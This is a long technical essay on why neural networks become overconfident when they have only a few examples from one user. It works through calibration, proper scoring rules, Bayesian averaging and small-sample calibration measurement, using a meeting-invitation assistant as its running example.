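# Calibrated uncertainty in neural networks trained on little data per user, and the case for probabilistic models

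## What does it mean for a model to be calibrated about one person?

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. If rain falls on about 70% of the days for which a weather service gave a 70% chance of rain, the service is calibrated at that level. Meteorologists were checking this a century ago. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed eight of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%. The same check applies to any model that outputs probabilities, and many machine-learning models do badly on it. Most often they are overconfident, meaning that their probabilities are more extreme than the observed frequencies warrant.

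This problem is awkward for software that serves one person, because it may have only a handful of that person's past choices to predict from. Neural networks, which are programs with adjustable numerical weights that training fits to examples, usually learn from far more. Probabilistic models are an alternative that considers many possible explanations of the user's behaviour and weights each by its plausibility. The problem also matters to people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, a forum survey, opens with a model that rates situations by human values and the question of how uncertain its ratings are.

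Suppose an assistant answers meeting invitations on behalf of its user. The user has accepted all five invitations so far. A sixth arrives, and the assistant must state the probability that the user wants to accept it.

### From scores to probabilities

A neural network classifier takes in whatever the assistant has on the invitation (the sender, the hour, the length of the meeting) and combines these inputs, layer by layer, through its weights. Out comes a score, the *logit*, which can be any number, positive or negative. The logistic function then squeezes the logit z into the range between 0 and 1:

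p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 becomes 0.50, a logit of 1 becomes 0.73 and a logit of 3 becomes 0.95. With more than two possible answers, the network produces one logit for each. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the outputs add up to one. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (Vasilev and D'yakonov, 2023) gives the full formula. In both cases the outputs have the form of probabilities, but whether events given a probability of 0.73 happen 73% of the time depends on the network's weights.

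Training usually sets the weights by *maximum likelihood*. For any setting of the weights, the network assigns a probability to each answer the user gave. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record, and training searches for the weights that maximize it. Suppose a model of the user has only one adjustable number, θ, the rate at which this person accepts invitations. If the user has accepted all five invitations so far, the likelihood is θ⁵, which is 0.03 at θ = 0.5, 0.33 at θ = 0.8 and 1 at θ = 1. Maximum likelihood therefore picks θ = 1, and the assistant predicts with 100% probability that the user will accept the next one.

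The best-fitting value is a *point estimate*, which the model then uses as if it were known to be right. A rate of 0.8 explained the record a third as well as a rate of 1, so it is still plausible, but the prediction ignores it. *Personalized Federated Learning of Probabilistic Models* (2024) links overconfident estimates to this reliance on a single hypothesis when observations are few.

### Calibrated is different from accurate

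Write X for what the model has to go on, f(X) for the probability it states, and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the user wants the meeting. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, define perfect calibration as

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A model is calibrated if, among all the occasions on which it stated a probability p, the outcome happened on a fraction p of them. A model that states 0.9 on occasions where the true frequency is 0.8 is overconfident at that level, with a calibration error of 0.1. A single forecast can't show whether a model is calibrated. If the assistant states 0.73 and the user declines, the forecast may still have been good, since 27 in every 100 such forecasts should end that way.

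Accuracy differs from calibration because it measures how often the likelier answer is right, regardless of how sure the model was. If every 0.8 in a calibrated model's output were changed to 0.99, its accuracy would stay the same, but it would no longer be calibrated. A model can also be calibrated but useless. If users as a whole accept half of their invitations, an assistant that states 0.5 every time, for everyone, is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the invitations people will accept from those they won't. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that a predictor that ignores its input and always states the overall frequencies meets the definition of calibration just as fully as one that states the true probabilities. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, illustrates this with ten pictures, seven of them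 of cats. A model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 has an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy) of zero.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that, on finite samples, an uninformative forecaster that always states the base rate has a measured calibration error no higher than that of an honest forecaster, and sometimes lower, under the measures used before it. Calibration is therefore a poor target on its own, and a model should be informative as well as calibrated.

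Calibration is worth demanding because a decision rule can then use the stated probability without adjusting it. For a yes-or-no choice, Silva Filho and colleagues give the rule of acting when the probability exceeds the loss from a wrong yes divided by the sum of the losses from a wrong yes and a wrong no. If accepting an unwanted meeting is four times as bad as declining a wanted one, the threshold is 0.8. An assistant that states a 0.73 probability that the user wants the meeting should therefore not accept it, while one that states 1 will. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) shows that someone who has only a calibrated predictor to go by should use the same threshold as someone who has the true probabilities.

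### Two scores that reward honesty

Because a calibrated forecaster can still be useless, we need a measure that reflects both calibration and informativeness. Two such measures are standard. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. (Brier's original version sums over both possible outcomes, so its scores are twice as large, which matters when comparing published figures.) An assistant that gives a 0.73 probability that the user will accept scores (1 − 0.73)² = 0.0729 if the user accepts and (0 − 0.73)² = 0.5329 if the user declines.

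Suppose that 0.73 is the true probability. The expected score is then 0.73 × 0.0729 + 0.27 × 0.5329 = 0.1971. If the assistant had stated 0.95 to look more decisive, the expected score would have been 0.2455, which is worse by 0.0484, or (0.95 − 0.73)². *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives the general formula, in which the expected penalty for stating q when the true probability is p is (q − p)². This penalty is zero only when q equals p, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the expected score.

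*Log loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the true probability of acceptance is 0.73, predicting 0.73 gives a loss of −ln 0.73 = 0.31 after an acceptance and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 after a refusal, for an expected loss of 0.58. Predicting 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05 after an acceptance and 3.00 after a refusal, for an expected loss of 0.85. Predicting 1 gives zero loss after an acceptance and infinite loss after a refusal. Like the Brier score, log loss has its lowest expected value only when the model predicts the true probability. Statisticians call such scores *strictly proper*.

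Both scores also penalize a forecaster who always states the base rate. As *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes, such a forecaster's Brier score settles at q(1 − q), where q is the base rate, so an assistant that says 0.5 to everyone gets 0.25. Silva Filho and colleagues split any proper score into a calibration loss and a refinement loss, which comes from giving the same probability to cases that turn out differently. The constant forecaster has a calibration loss of zero, so its entire score is refinement loss.

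Most neural networks are trained by minimising log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the same as maximising the likelihood. A network trained this way can still be miscalibrated, because log loss rewards forecasting the true probabilities only on average over the whole population of cases, and training uses only a sample. On a sample of five acceptances, the log loss of a constant forecast p is −ln p, which keeps falling until p reaches 1. Any reason to forecast a lower probability has to come from outside those five observations.

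### Bayes' rule

Other people's behaviour is one place to look. Most people decline some meetings, so a user who accepts everything for ever would be unusual, and a good forecast should give that some weight. Bayes' rule says how much. In words, the plausibility of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its plausibility beforehand multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. In symbols, with θ for the user's unknown acceptance rate and D for the record so far,

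P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / P(D).

P(θ) is the *prior*, P(θ | D) the *posterior*, and P(D | θ) the same likelihood as before. P(D) is a constant that makes the posterior add up to one.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that users come in only three kinds.

| Acceptance rate θ | Share of users (prior) | Chance of five in five, θ⁵ | Share among users with this record (posterior) |
|---|---|---|---|
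| 0.2 | 20% | 0.0003 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.031 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.328 | 78% |

After five acceptances, the user is very unlikely to be of the first kind but could be either of the other two. The *predictive probability* for the sixth invitation is the average of the acceptance rates, weighted by their posterior shares. It comes to 0.73, whereas maximum likelihood gave 1. The forum survey on alignment notes that training a network with the common penalty on large weights finds the peak of a posterior, if the prior on the weights is a bell curve. That helps, but the result is still a point estimate. The peak in the table is 0.8, and an assistant that used only the peak would state 0.8 and ignore the 22% of such users who accept half of their invitations.

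### Two users at 0.73

Real acceptance rates can take any value, so suppose a second user of the same assistant has accepted 365 of 500 invitations, or 73%. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.73 both to the first user accepting a sixth invitation and to the second user accepting the next one. Both predictions may be right, though the grounds for them are very different.

The second user's long-run rate is almost settled, since ordinary sampling error puts it between roughly 0.69 and 0.77. The remaining uncertainty comes from variation between one invitation and the next, which five hundred more observations would not remove. This is called *irreducible*, or *aleatoric*, uncertainty. The first user's rate is itself in doubt and could be 0.5 or 0.8. More observations would settle it, so this part of the uncertainty is *reducible*, or *epistemic*. One refusal lowers the first user's probability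 from 0.73 to 0.67 under the prior in the table, but it moves the second user's observed rate only from 0.730 to 0.729.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) quotes a comparison with a weather forecaster, who may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate 20% but be very unsure of it for lack of data. The paper also concedes a point that Bayesians often make, which in our example means that if the assistant must accept or decline immediately, only the 0.73 matters, not where it came from. Its origin matters once the assistant can wait or ask the user a question, because a question can remove only the reducible part of the uncertainty.

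The two kinds of uncertainty are less distinct than their names suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a new input can remove uncertainty that looked irreducible. If the assistant could read the second user's calendar, many of the refusals might turn out to be scheduling clashes. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers disagree about which kind a model's own limitations belong to. Young (2026) poses the sharpest challenge in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, with a case where all the data come from one situation and the question concerns another. For the assistant, five hundred weekday invitations may carry no information about whether the user takes meetings on a Sunday. In that case, another five hundred would not help, but a single Sunday invitation might settle it. Young's proof depends on a complete separation between the two situations, which is rare in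 practice, but he also shows that a slight overlap helps little when the sample is small.

### Calibrated on average, wrong about each user

The definition of calibration pools all occasions on which the model stated p, whoever the user was, so errors about different people can cancel. For example, the assistant might state a 0.7 probability of acceptance for each of 200 invitations, 100 to Ana and 100 to Ben. Ana accepts 90 of hers and Ben accepts 50 of his. Together they accept 140, exactly 70%, so the assistant is calibrated by this definition. Yet its estimate is 0.2 too low for Ana and 0.2 too high for Ben, who will end up in meetings he didn't want as a result.

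Gopalan and Hu describe the same failure in medicine. A predictor of disease risk may be calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain history, who are too few to affect the overall figure. A stricter standard, *multicalibration*, requires calibration within each of many chosen subgroups. The standard in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) is stricter still, because it must hold for every input. Calibration for one user is stricter than calibration on average but less strict than calibration for every input. It keeps the usual definition but counts only that user's invitations.

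Work on recommender systems suggests that the distinction has practical consequences. *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) reports an expected calibration error of 0.1284 for an uncorrected model on ML10M, a large set of film ratings. One correction shared by all users cut this error to 0.0046, and a correction fitted to each user cut it to 0.0011. Although the shared correction had already removed nearly all of the average error, the individual correction further improved the recommendations built on those probabilities. Their F1, a standard measure of quality, rose by about 5%, from 0.2175 to 0.2293.

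Bayes' rule does not immediately give calibration for each user either. If the prior in the table is right, 73% of all users who accepted five out of five will accept the sixth, so the forecast is calibrated for that group. But each user in the group accepts at a rate of 0.5, 0.8 or, very occasionally, 0.2, not 0.73, and five responses are too few to determine which. As a user's record grows, fewer users share it, and the forecast moves towards that user's own rate. Until then, the best available probability for one user is the acceptance rate among all users with the same record.

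### Why data about one person stay scarce

If a service has a million users who have each answered five invitations, it has five million examples but only five about any one user, however many more people sign up. Of those five, three might be from the user's manager, two from clients, and none for a Friday evening. Old answers become outdated as users change jobs and habits, and collecting new ones takes up the attention the assistant was supposed to save. Judgements that people reach only after long thought are even slower to collect, which was also a difficulty in a 2018 study of predicting people's deliberate judgements.

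A user's few examples are also seldom a representative sample. *Personalization of Deep Learning* (2019) warns that one individual's data may be scarce, biased, or missing some classes. The invitation record, for example, contains no refusals, so a network cannot learn from it what this user's refusals look like.

Some critics argue for giving up on personalised AI because nobody could build a comprehensive set of preferences for every user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this objection "valid but overstated" and replies that exhaustive records are unnecessary, because a model can learn from a few examples, be trained in advance to adapt quickly, or choose the most informative questions to ask. The reply is reasonable, but it accepts that the record for each user will be short. To choose the most informative question,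 a model also needs some measure of how uncertain it still is about the user's preferences after the answers so far.

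## Why do neural networks become overconfident when examples are few?

Fitting a single acceptance rate to five acceptances gave a forecast of 100%, because the record contained no refusals. A neural network has far more adjustable numbers than that model and can give different forecasts for different invitations. This flexibility usually makes the overconfidence worse, for several separate reasons, one of which persists even when data are fairly plentiful.

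### Weights that grow without new evidence

The simplest case has one weight w and one input x, so the logit is wx. This is a case of *logistic regression*, which passes a weighted sum of inputs through the logistic function, as the last layer of a yes-or-no neural classifier does. Suppose x = 1 for any invitation from a colleague, and the user has accepted five such invitations. The model gives each acceptance the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), so the average log loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)). The loss keeps falling as w grows and never reaches a minimum.

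Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 1, it goes through these values:

| Weight w | Stated probability of acceptance | Average log loss | Training steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | about 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 22,000 |

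Every row uses the same five acceptances as evidence. Between w = 2 and w = 5, the odds of acceptance rise from about 7 to 1 to about 150 to 1, only because the training run is longer. Growth slows as the loss flattens, but it doesn't stop.

The same thing happens with many weights whenever the data are *linearly separable*, meaning that some setting of the weights gives a positive logit to every accepted invitation and a negative one to every refused invitation. Doubling all these weights doubles every logit, which gives every recorded answer a higher probability and lowers the loss, so no finite setting is the best one. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) restates the result, proved in earlier work, that the length of the weight vector then goes to infinity while its direction settles on the one that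 leaves the widest margin between the two groups.

The direction of the weight vector determines which answer the model favours, and its length determines how extreme the probabilities are. Accuracy depends only on the direction, so an engineer who monitors only accuracy will not notice the weights growing. *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (Zhao, Chen and Oymak, 2020) extends the argument to deep networks. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still reduce its loss by scaling up its logits, which pushes its confidence towards 100% on new cases as well as training examples.

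### How long must a record be to rule out a perfect fit?

A model with at least as many input features as examples can almost always fit those examples perfectly. Wu and colleagues give a short proof. If the input vectors of n examples are linearly independent, n equations in at least n unknowns have a solution for any set of answers, even if the user chose them by tossing a coin. An assistant that describes each invitation by 100 features can therefore perfectly fit nearly any record of up to 100 invitations.

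With more examples than inputs, the chance of a perfect fit drops quickly. Suppose the answers really are coin tosses, and the inputs are in general position (no accidental alignments). A classical counting argument gives the number of answer patterns that d weights can fit perfectly, out of 2ⁿ possible patterns, as

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With five inputs, this covers all patterns for five examples, half of them for ten examples, and about 1% for twenty.

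Emmanuel Candès and Pragya Sur proved in 2020 that in large problems with Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs, the drop becomes a sharp threshold. If the inputs carry no information about the answers, a finite maximum-likelihood solution exists when there are more than two examples per weight and almost surely does not when there are fewer. Informative inputs raise the threshold because a predictable user is easier to fit perfectly, so more predictable users need more examples before maximum likelihood gives a finite solution.

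### Overconfidence when the model is right and data are plentiful

It would be natural to conclude that a smaller model or a longer record cures the problem. Bai and colleagues proved that this is only partly true. They consider logistic regression in the most favourable setting they can find, where the true probabilities really do follow a logistic model with some weight vector w\*, and examples far outnumber weights. The inputs are independent Gaussians, and training is plain maximum likelihood. Let n and d grow together so that d/n approaches a small constant κ. Then for every stated probability p between 0.5 and 1,

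p − P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) → C(p, κ) > 0, and C(p, κ) ≈ C(p) × κ when κ is small.

The model is overconfident at every confidence level, by an amount proportional to the number of weights per training example. Doubling the data roughly halves its overconfidence. By symmetry, predicted probabilities below 0.5 are too low.

The proof relies on two errors in the fitted weight vector. The vector is too long, because random errors spread over many weights add to its length, and it points in a slightly wrong direction. Among all cases to which the fitted model gives the same positive logit z, the true logits form a bell curve centred on a value smaller than z, which alone makes p too high. The spread of the true logits adds to the overconfidence, because the logistic curve flattens as the logit rises. For instance, true logits of 1 and 5 average 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95, but their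 probabilities (0.73 and 0.99) average only 0.86. Most of the technical work is in finding how large the two errors are in the limit.

Bai and colleagues also simulated 2,000 examples with 100 inputs, and the fitted model was overconfident at every level. A rough calculation from their formula, assuming a true weight vector of length 1, suggests that when such a model predicts a probability of 0.8, the event happens about 73% of the time, even with 20 examples for every weight. In further simulations, they varied the ratio of inputs to examples (d/n) from 0.01 to 0.25, and the gap grew with the ratio, closely following the theory.

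The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, no regularization (any technique that keeps the weights small), and a number of weights that grows with the number of examples. If the number of weights stays fixed as data accumulate, classical theory applies, and overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely at any given confidence level. To test the result beyond these assumptions, Bai and colleagues fitted logistic regression to 25,000 small photographs from five categories, with 3,072 inputs each, and again found overconfidence. It appeared with the real labels and with artificial labels drawn from the fitted model, for which logistic regression is correct by construction.

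They also found a counterexample by replacing the logistic function with a curve of a different shape. The resulting model was underconfident, but only slightly and only for probabilities between about 0.50 and 0.51. I think the theorem describes the best case for personalisation, where the user has a long record and the model has few inputs. The user with five invitations is in the separable regime, where the theorem doesn't apply and overconfidence is greater.

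### Certainty far from the data

Now suppose all the invitations on record were for meetings of up to an hour, and the next one is for an all-day workshop. Most modern networks build their outputs from *ReLU* units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. A network of such units is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions, according to which units are active, and within each region the logit changes linearly with the inputs.

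Along a straight line away from the data, the logit changes at a constant rate after the last boundary between regions. Unless that rate is zero, the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1 as the distance grows. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, this happens in almost every direction.

A network with two units is enough to show it. With x for the length of the meeting in hours, let the logit be

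z = 0.5 + 1.5 × max(0, x − 0.5) − 0.5 × max(0, x − 1).

For a one-hour meeting, the logit z is 1.25 and the probability of acceptance is 0.78, which is reasonable for a user who accepts most short meetings. Each hour beyond the first adds 1 to the logit, so an eight-hour workshop gets a logit of 8.25 and a probability of 0.9997, although the user has never been invited to anything like it. Training could not correct the slope at these lengths because the data had no examples there.

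Networks can be overconfident even within the range of their training data, in gaps between observations. Willette, Lee and Hwang (2021), in *Improving Uncertainty Calibration via Prior Augmented Data*, sampled a wavy curve with a little noise, drawing 100 points with inputs between 0 and 0.4 and another 100 between 0.8 and 1. Several kinds of network made confident predictions in the gap, including some designed to represent their own uncertainty. Willette and colleagues conjecture that a major cause is a failure to return to the prior where there is little data. For the workshop, returning to the prior would mean forecasting close to the rate at which people in general accept all-day events.

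### Many functions fit the same few examples

A short record also leaves open which features of an invitation mattered. Suppose another user has accepted three invitations from her manager, all for morning meetings, and refused two from clients, both for afternoon meetings. Either the sender or the hour could explain all five answers. If her manager now proposes an afternoon meeting, the two explanations predict different answers.

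One input is +1 for the manager and −1 for a client, and the other is +1 for morning and −1 for afternoon. Both weights start at zero, and training continues until the model gives each recorded answer a probability of 0.993. Gradient descent gives the sender and the hour equal weights, so they cancel for the new invitation and the model predicts 0.5. But an engineer could just as reasonably have coded the hour as +2 and −2. After the same training, the hour would count four times as much as the sender, and the model would predict 0.05. Coding the sender as +2 and −2 instead would give 0.95.

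All three models fit the record equally well, and the choice of code has nothing to do with the user. In a larger network, the random initial weights have a similar influence. With a point estimate, the assistant uses whichever function the training run happened to reach, so it may state 0.95 where another run would have led it to state 0.05. Averaging over the candidates, as Bayes' rule did with the three kinds of user, would move the forecast back towards 0.5.

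### Experiments that shrink the training set

If these arguments are right, networks should become more overconfident as the training set shrinks. Zhao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 categories, with 500 training images per category. They trained the same large network on samples of 5%, 10%, 60% and 100% of the training set. Overconfidence grew as the sample shrank, mainly because accuracy fell and confidence did not fall with it.

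In a second experiment they cut only half of the categories, to 50 images each, and left the rest alone:

| Categories | Average accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to 50 images each | 0.396 | 0.728 | 0.332 |
| Left at full size | 0.841 | 0.909 | 0.068 |

The gap is nearly five times as large for the categories with few images. Some of this difference probably comes from the imbalance, since a network trained on ten times as many images of one category as of another will tend to favour the larger one. But the first experiment had no such imbalance and showed the same pattern, so scarcity itself seems to matter too.

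Noisy labels instead made the network underconfident. When Zhao and colleagues gave random labels to 30% of the training images in half of the categories, average confidence on those categories was 0.627 against an accuracy of 0.689. They attribute this to training having ended before the network fitted the noisy labels perfectly. A user who answers inconsistently might therefore get underconfident forecasts, but only if the network has not memorised the inconsistencies, and five examples are easy to memorise.

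In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) trained image classifiers on much smaller samples, taken from several collections including ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Their smallest ImageNet subset had about 2.3 images per category. On small subsets, a large network could classify every training image correctly within a few thousand steps. After that, its log loss on unseen images rose steeply while its error rate stayed roughly flat.

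We would expect this pattern if the weights keep growing in length after their direction has settled. Bornschein and colleagues interpret it similarly, as networks becoming overconfident without making worse choices. Two further results support this interpretation. Rescaling all the logits by a single number, fitted on held-out images, removed the rise in log loss. With this correction, using a network with 16 times as many parameters as the standard one did no harm even on the smallest subset, which suggests that network size was not the main problem.

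However, even 2.3 images per category amounts to about 2,300 images in total, so Bornschein and colleagues could set aside a tenth of them to fit the correction. With only five invitations, a tenth is less than one example, so the same split is impossible.

### Are current pretrained models still overconfident?

Much of the literature starts from a 2017 paper by Chuan Guo and colleagues, which found that the image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident. Bai and colleagues quote one of its results, in which a network trained only on CIFAR-100 had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. Practitioners now pretrain a model on a very large dataset and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for the task at hand.

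Newer image models are not always overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older designs with three newer ones that had extensive pretraining and regularization. On ImageNet, the newer models were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 0.094, while an older model with 81.8% accuracy had an error of 0.038. The newer models' calibration improved on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images, because corruption lowers accuracy faster than confidence, which offset their underconfidence. The study did not test which feature of the newer models causes the underconfidence.

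*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes CLIP and SigLIP, two widely used models that match images with text, as underconfident because their raw similarity scores give nearly uniform probabilities. But it describes models trained for a specific task as somewhat overconfident when the data differ from what they were trained on.

The ImageNet pattern did not hold when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on four sets of medical images, which ranged from 780 breast ultrasounds to 109,309 retinal scans. Models built on convolutions (filters that slide across the image) were better calibrated than transformers on all four sets, whatever their generation. When the researchers corrupted the skin-lesion images, calibration error rose with classification error, even for the newer designs. They infer that the earlier robustness came from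 pretraining on vast amounts of similar data rather than from the design of the networks. If so, an assistant can't rely on that robustness when a user's habits differ from the pretraining data.

There is less evidence on language models. *CALIBER* (2026) trains language models on mathematical problems to state better-calibrated confidence and tests them on other kinds of question. Calibration improved on two of the three unfamiliar test sets, GPQA and TriviaQA, but visible errors remained. None of these studies fine-tunes a model on a handful of examples from one person, and even 780 images is a large number by that standard. Whether a current pretrained model would become overconfident after five examples is therefore an open question, and probably depends on how the fine-tuning proceeds.

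### Do regularization, early stopping and pretraining already solve the problem?

Practitioners have long had ways to restrain a network, and a sceptic could say that the mechanisms above only afflict people who don't use them. There is a good deal to this. The most common restraint adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. In the one-weight model, let the penalty be λw²/2, where λ sets its strength. The optimum is now finite for any λ above zero:

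| Penalty strength λ | Best weight | Stated probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.97 |

Bai and colleagues agree that such a penalty will generally reduce calibration error in their setting too, although the penalty strength that gives the best accuracy may not give the best calibration.

Choosing λ is difficult. Engineers usually do it by cross-validation, which trains the model on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and keeps the λ that predicts the held-out part best. If all five answers are acceptances, every held-out answer is an acceptance too, so the model that predicts acceptance most confidently always scores best. Cross-validation therefore selects the weakest penalty available, and the model is overconfident again.

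Medical statisticians have seen a milder form of this problem in models that predict a patient's risk. *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* confirms that models fitted by maximum likelihood make overly extreme predictions for new patients when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters. A penalty helps on average, but Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) point out in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models* that its strength is an uncertain estimate from the same data. They found the resulting models unreliable, especially with small samples.

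The usual measure in this field is the *calibration slope*, which is 1 when the logits have the right spread and below 1 when they are too extreme. *To tune or not to tune* cites evidence that penalized models have slopes close to 1 on average, but that the slopes vary so much in small datasets that an improvement is not guaranteed in any one of them. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* likewise finds that penalized models overfit less on average than maximum likelihood, but that their performance varies slightly more. For personalisation, this variability matters more than the average, because each user is a single small dataset and a good average can hide opposite errors, as it did with Ana and Ben.

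Early stopping, which ends training before the weights have grown too large, has similar strengths and weaknesses. Wu and colleagues prove that, when the logistic model is correct, gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time approaches the true probabilities as data accumulate, even with more weights than examples. If training continues to convergence, the log loss on new cases is unbounded and the calibration error does not fall to zero. They also show that gradient descent follows a path fairly close to the one traced by varying λ. However, the stopping time in their theorem depends on the true weights, and they say the procedure is not a practical algorithm.

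Engineers stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, show that this point is a compromise between calibration error and refinement error, which reach their minima at different times in training. A network stopped there still has some calibration error. If the held-out set contains only acceptances, the loss has no minimum at which to stop.

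Pretraining is the most promising of the three because it brings in information from outside the user's record. A model pretrained on many users can start from a sensible forecast for people in general. But without fine-tuning, it has no information specific to this user, and fine-tuning on five examples usually adjusts far more than five weights, which makes a perfect fit possible again. How far the forecast moves then depends on the number of fine-tuning steps. If the one-weight model starts at 0.5, as before, it passes 0.73 (the forecast Bayes' rule gave for this record) between its second and third steps and reaches 0.88 by the eighth. There is a good stopping point, but we can't find it from the five acceptances.

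## Can calibration be measured and repaired with a handful of examples?

An engineer could also correct the probabilities after training, which is called *recalibration*. This leaves the network's weights unchanged and uses held-out data to learn how to adjust its outputs. If the weight vector is mainly too long, rescaling the logits addresses the fault directly. The correction takes seconds to compute and needs nothing from the network except its outputs.

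Correcting calibration after training may even be better than restraining the network during it. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tracked a 110-layer classifier as it trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its log loss on test images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so stopping at the lowest log loss would have lost two percentage points of accuracy. The researchers also found that a single-parameter correction worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets.

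An assistant with one user's record can hold out very few examples to check whether its probabilities are wrong, let alone to correct them.

### How many predictions does a check take?

Suppose the assistant has assigned a 0.9 probability of acceptance to each of 20 invitations sent to one user. If it is calibrated, the user will accept 18 on average, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 1.3. If the true rate is 0.8, the average is 16 and the standard deviation is 1.8. The probability of exactly 17 acceptances is 19% in the first case and 21% in the second, so observing 17 gives almost no evidence about which rate is correct.

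The standard error of an observed frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.067 for these 20 predictions. Reducing it to 0.03 takes 100 predictions near 0.9. If the assistant gives a probability near 0.9 for one invitation in five, the user must answer 500 invitations to produce those 100 predictions, which takes almost a year at ten a week.

### Why a perfect model gets a positive calibration error

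To compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE), researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence, often 15 bins of equal width. Within each bin they take the gap between the average confidence c and the observed accuracy a, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |a_m − c_m|, summed over the bins m.

Taking the absolute value inflates the measured error on small samples, because chance deviations in either direction count as error. If a model always states 0.9 and is perfectly calibrated for every user, its true error is zero. But when it is scored separately for each user on four invitations, all four fall in one bin, and the observed frequency can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The gap between that frequency and 0.9 is therefore at least 0.1, and on average it is 0.13. Averaging over a million users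 still gives 0.13. The expected gap falls to 0.05 with 20 invitations per user and to 0.02 with 100.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias in calibration error estimates by simulating models whose true calibration error they could compute. They fitted the simulations to the outputs of real image classifiers and found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. So did a rule that uses the largest number of bins for which observed accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. The bias also affects which recalibration method an engineer chooses. Across ten trained networks, choosing among three methods with the standard measure found the best one three times, and choosing with the new rule found it seven times.

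Even with better estimators, small samples aren't enough to detect small calibration errors. In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues could reliably detect only errors larger than 10% with fewer than 500 examples. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples.

Using fewer bins reduces the upward bias but adds a downward one. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can hide miscalibration but cannot exaggerate it, because predictions that are too high in one part of a bin cancel out those that are too low in another. With 15 bins, the measured error of a recalibrated ImageNet classifier was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

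Kumar and colleagues also analyse an estimator from meteorology that corrects the upward bias. For each bin it takes the squared gap and subtracts an estimate of how much of it is due to chance:

(a − c)² − a(1 − a)/(n − 1), where n is the number of predictions in the bin.

In the example with four invitations, a user who accepts all four contributes 0.01, and a user who accepts three contributes −0.04. Because a squared error can't be negative, these contributions are meaningful only when averaged over many users. The expected average is exactly zero if the model is calibrated, and 0.01 if each user's true rate differs from 0.9 by 0.1. With a thousand users and independent answers, the standard error of the average is only about 0.001 when the model is calibrated. A service can therefore estimate how far its forecasts generally are from individual users' true rates, even when every record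 is too short to show which users' forecasts are wrong. The method would also catch the errors about Ana and Ben, which cancel out in a pooled check.

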